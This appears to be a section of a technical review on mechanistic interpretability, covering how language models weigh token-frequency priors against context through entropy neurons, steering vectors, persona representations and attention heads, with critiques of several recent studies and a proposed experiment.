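In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) trace the use of word frequencies to a single direction in the residual stream. They counted tokens in the Pile and used least squares to find the vector whose logits best match the log frequencies. This vector closely reproduces the frequencies in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. In Pythia, most of the match develops within a few hundred training steps.

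The final state of the stream is then λ times this vector plus a remainder at right angles to it, which gives

p(token | context) ∝ frequency(token)^λ × context factor(token)

On passages from Wikipedia, λ starts high and falls as the context grows. It stays high if the tokens are in random order. When a passage switches to a different article at token 100 or 200, λ jumps up and then falls again, so λ depends on how informative the context is, not only on its length. In Llama-3.1-70B it becomes negative, which suppresses common words. Artificially reducing λ improved a small Llama model's performance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Increasing λ or making equally large changes in random directions lowered performance.

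Liu and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule with an adjustable prior. But any forecast can be factored this way, so the factorization isn't evidence of Bayesian inference. Under Bayes' rule, the exponent on the prior is 1 for every context, and the prior loses influence because the likelihood becomes more uneven. A falling λ therefore differs from a falling prior weight. The context factor can also favour common words, because the unembedding matrix doesn't preserve right angles.

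They also argue that token-frequency neurons are only one way of writing along this direction. That may be true of how the neurons act, but the two measures of reliance on the prior can give conflicting results. For example, the neuron that suppresses common words should lower λ, but it brings the forecast closer to the word frequencies.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

The best confirmation of the mechanism comes from the overconfident GPT-2 models without layer normalization. In GPT-2 Medium, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* identifies the same three strongest entropy neurons before and after normalization is removed. Fixing their activations at the average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalization. Average output entropy was 2.86 in the original model and 2.53 in the one without normalization. A control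 model that had the same additional training but kept normalization also showed a weaker effect, so the training explains part of the change. According to the paper, these neurons' loss of function probably accounts for only some of the overconfidence.

*INTRYGUE* (2026) extends the ablations to answers in CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts. Fixing 30 entropy neurons at their average activations consistently lowered the entropy of the generated answers, whereas doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect.

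There is weaker evidence that these neurons determine whether a model answers from stored knowledge or from context. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave five models prompts that contradict a known fact, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of Italy followed by "Paris is the capital of". "France" counts as an answer from memory, "Italy" as an answer from context, and anything else as neither. They then fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the context, with the average for random sets of the same number of neurons in brackets.

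| Model | From memory to context | From neither to context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 (1.2) | 3.3 (0.4) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.0 (0.7) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 (0.2) | 2.5 (0.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 (0.6) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 (0.9) | 6.2 (0.2) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. In four of the models, answers that had matched neither memory nor the context switched to the context more often when these neurons were ablated than when random neurons were. But switches from memory to the context exceeded the random-neuron control in only two models, and only 0.1% to 1.0% of all answers changed source. So small an effect is unsurprising, because the models always output their most probable token, and rescaling all the logits equally can't change which token that is. The test therefore measures only the neurons' other effects.

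The size of the effect also depends heavily on the value at which the neurons are fixed. In Llama-3-8B, fixing them at their average activation changed the source of 0.5% of answers, while fixing them three standard deviations above average changed the source of 99.5%. Such extreme activations probably disrupt the whole model. The study also found that neurons in Llama-3-8B that write into the null space have smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights aren't a reliable criterion for finding them.

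After pretraining, developers usually post-train a language model to follow instructions, which often changes its confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because neurons with unchanged output weights can still activate differently if earlier layers have changed.

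Single neurons may also be the wrong unit for studying how models handle word frequencies. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) found that the neurons with a strong influence on rare tokens are scattered through the network but activate in a coordinated way. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that the direction matters more than any particular neuron that writes to it.

### Three ways to become less certain

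A component that lowers confidence doesn't necessarily give the prior more weight. Three operations can make a forecast *p* less certain, and they have different effects:

- *Temperature* divides all logits by the same number *T*, which gives probabilities proportional to p^(1/T). Entropy neurons do this, to the extent that they act through normalization.
- A *log-probability shift* adds a multiple *c* of the prior's logarithm to the logits, which gives probabilities proportional to p × prior^c. Token-frequency neurons do this.
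- *Averaging* gives (1 − w) × p + w × prior, where *w* is the prior weight. Laplace's rule and the start-token mechanism do this.

This example starts with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and gives a prior one third of the weight. In the table, the temperature and the shift are set to match the first probability from averaging wherever possible.

| Operation | Uniform prior | Prior of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |
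|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.511, 0.311, 0.178 | 0.467, 0.267, 0.267 |
| Temperature | 0.511, 0.327, 0.162 | 0.467, 0.335, 0.198 |
| Log-probability shift | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.467, 0.233, 0.300 |

No temperature reproduces the averaged forecast exactly. With the uniform prior, a temperature of 1.40 gives the right ratio between the first two tokens, but matching the ratio between the last two takes a temperature of 1.96. A shift towards a uniform prior doesn't change the forecast, because it adds the same amount to every logit. With the second prior, the shift leaves the first two tokens in their original ratio of 2 to 1, while averaging reduces it to 1.75 to 1. If the second prior had two thirds of the weight, averaging would make the third token the most probable, which a change of temperature cannot do.

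In the first column, temperature comes within about 0.001 nats of averaging, so a test could easily miss the difference. The gap grows when the context almost rules out a token. With a forecast of (0.9, 0.0999, 0.0001) and one third of the weight on a uniform prior, averaging gives the last token a probability of 0.111. The temperature that gives the first token the same probability as averaging gives the last token only 0.014. Protecting against unseen outcomes is one of the main reasons for using pseudo-counts, and temperature does it poorly.

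With only two outcomes, averaging a forecast with a uniform prior always gives the same result as applying some temperature. We therefore can't tell from a single coin forecast which operation was used. But the required temperature varies with the forecast. At a prior weight of one third, it is 1.85 for a 90% forecast and 1.51 for a 60% forecast.

Each operation can be the correct Bayesian computation for a different problem. Averaging correctly combines the forecasts of several possible tasks. Shifting the logits by the log prior is correct when the tokens themselves are the hypotheses. Scaling the logits is correct when they contain average evidence and the network needs the total. This was the case in the common-cause networks, where layer normalization nearly doubled the log-odds after a second clue. So we can't tell just from a neuron's effect on entropy which of these problems, if any,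 it helps to solve.

Averaging is also hard to do just before the output. To turn (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into the first averaged forecast, the three log-probabilities must change by −0.16, +0.04 and +0.58, and these amounts depend on the forecast. A neuron that writes along a fixed direction can't produce the right changes for every forecast. Earlier layers could average frequencies before the network converts them to logits, as the induction heads with a start token do.

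### Word functions and personas

A pretrained model might also represent uncertainty about the task, as the small dice and Markov networks do with their triangle of task vectors. Yan and colleagues looked for this geometry in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 simple word functions, such as translating English words into French or giving antonyms. The hidden states moved towards the correct task's corner as the prompt included more example pairs.

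Each unfamiliar task applied an unnatural transformation to the input word or the answer. The hidden states on prompts for these tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to the space spanned by the familiar tasks' vectors. The familiar tasks' geometry was clearest in the middle layers, except in Gemma-3-4B.

The movement towards the corners resembles that in the small networks, but the right angles are again weak evidence by themselves, and Yan and colleagues haven't repeated their suppression experiments in pretrained models. They also assumed which tasks were familiar and which were unfamiliar, since nobody has a list of the tasks in the training text.

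In their second test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 0 and 128 first-person statements typical of one persona, followed by the cue "Another statement about myself:". They expressed the hidden state at the cue as a weighted combination of three persona vectors, obtained from other statements, with weights that sum to one. As the number of statements increased, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95, while the other two fell almost to zero. A test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a similar result.

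The starting value is little evidence about the model, because with no statements the prompt is the same whichever persona is correct, so the correct persona's weight averages exactly 1/3 over the three cases. The final value is also unsurprising if the hidden states converge to the averages that define the vectors. The rate at which the weight changes between these values is more interesting, but there is no exact posterior to compare it with.

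A rough calculation gives reason for caution in treating these weights as probabilities. With three equally likely personas, a posterior of 0.95 needs about 3.6 nats of evidence against each alternative. Spread evenly over 128 statements, that is only about 0.03 nats each, which seems very little for statements chosen to be typical of one persona. The weights may have levelled off much earlier, or they may follow the order of the probabilities without matching their size. Yan and colleagues describe the result as qualitative and their evidence from pretrained models as observational.

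### Steering as a change of prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured a model's answers instead of its hidden states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, then asked whether it would say a given statement. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its hidden states, computed as the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts.

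Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that matches the persona is

log-odds = b + a × m + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, *m* is the strength of steering, *a* is its effect per unit, and *N* is the number of examples in the prompt. The last term represents the evidence from the context and has the same form as the evidence term in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for training, where *N* is the number of training steps.

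Suppose *b* is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero after 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. Moderate steering can change the number of examples needed severalfold. Near the crossing point, adding one or two nats to the log-odds turns an unlikely answer into a likely one.

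For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's answer probabilities across five personas. The predicted crossing points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones. The formula also worked for a sentiment task in which the examples swapped the positive, neutral and negative labels. It holds only for moderate steering, and steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The formula was fitted to averages over many prompts, not to single answers.

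Bigelow and colleagues conclude that steering changes the prior while examples add evidence. The measurements support the claim that the two effects add in log-odds, but they can't establish that steering changes the prior, because a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect. If a later layer reads the persona from a single direction, adding a vector along that direction shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, whether or not the model represents a prior.

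If independent examples each favour the persona equally, the log-odds should grow in proportion to *N*, as with the two-coin predictor. A positive exponent α means they grow more slowly. The model could be underweighting later examples, or it may be inferring correctly because the alternative explanations also fit better as examples accumulate, as happens with nested Markov families. Without a known prior, the fitted exponent can't distinguish these two cases.

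Every example in the persona tests also supported the same persona. Mixing in contrary examples would test whether opposing evidence cancels out as Bayes' rule requires. Another test would compare Yan and colleagues' weights with the answer probabilities on the same prompts, since both studies used the same model and similar persona data.

### Heads for recognizing and learning tasks

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) searched for the attention heads that handle each of two jobs in classification. In their terms, *task recognition* means identifying the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and *task learning* means matching each text to its label. Their recognition heads are unrelated to the task recognition head in the Markov networks, which identifies one chain from a pool.

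They scored attention heads by the direction of their outputs. A recognition head's output has a large component in the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. A learning head's component in that space points mainly from the wrong labels towards the right one. They tested six models on seven datasets with eight examples per prompt, and removed the top-scoring 3% of heads of each type.

Before any heads were removed, almost all of Llama3-8B's answers were labels from the prompt. Removing the recognition heads cut this share to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of answers that were labels from the prompt by only about 10%. Some of this difference is expected, because the method selects recognition heads for writing towards the labels.

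Changing the prompts gives more independent evidence. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, the model had no usable link between text and label to learn. Removing the learning heads then hardly mattered, but removing the recognition heads was still very harmful. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, removing the recognition heads mattered much less, while the learning heads were as important as before.

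The second result also suggests that the recognition heads respond more strongly to familiar label words, and that other heads take over when the labels are unfamiliar. If the recognition heads identified whatever labels appear in the context, they should matter for 0 and 1 as well.

Induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, in the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning. In the Markov networks, by contrast, induction heads carry out the generalizing strategy. The circuit may be similar in both cases, but attending to earlier labels and copying them is enough to make all the labels in the prompt more probable without favoring the correct one.

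Yang and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples. Outputs from recognition heads restored much of the classification accuracy. Outputs from learning heads worked better for writing film reviews with a requested sentiment, according to ratings by another language model.

These two types of head don't correspond to the memorizing and generalizing predictors. A learning head may supply knowledge from training, such as that a cheerful review is positive, as well as new information from the prompt. The arbitrary labels come closer to requiring learning from context, but the experiments measure which answer the model gives, not whether its confidence rises at the right rate with the number of examples.

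### The missing test of confidence neurons

A literature search found no study that looks for entropy neurons in networks trained on tasks with a known posterior. Agarwal and colleagues come closest. They compare output entropy with exact values at every position, but they don't test whether particular neurons produce the match.

Small networks have plenty of room for such neurons. The Markov networks with ten states have a 64-dimensional residual stream and only ten outputs, so at least 54 directions have no direct effect on the logits, compared with about a dozen of 768 in GPT-2 Small. But almost any component could use those directions to increase the stream's norm without changing the logits directly, so dedicated neurons may be unnecessary.

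A useful experiment would be to train a network on sources with at least three symbols and vary the number of observations while keeping the symbol frequencies the same. If a neuron helps to set the weight of the prior, its activation should depend on the number of observations. Fixing the activation at its value for a long context should make forecasts from short contexts overconfident by a predictable amount. Comparing the whole forecast with the Bayesian one would show whether the network averages the prior with the observed frequencies or only changes the temperature, which entropy alone can't show.

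Until someone runs such a test, the evidence from pretrained models fits several explanations. Entropy neurons might approximate the correct prior weight, compensate for overconfidence that arises elsewhere in the network, or hedge predictions in general to lower the average loss. All three would reduce the loss from confident mistakes, so the existing ablations can't distinguish between them.
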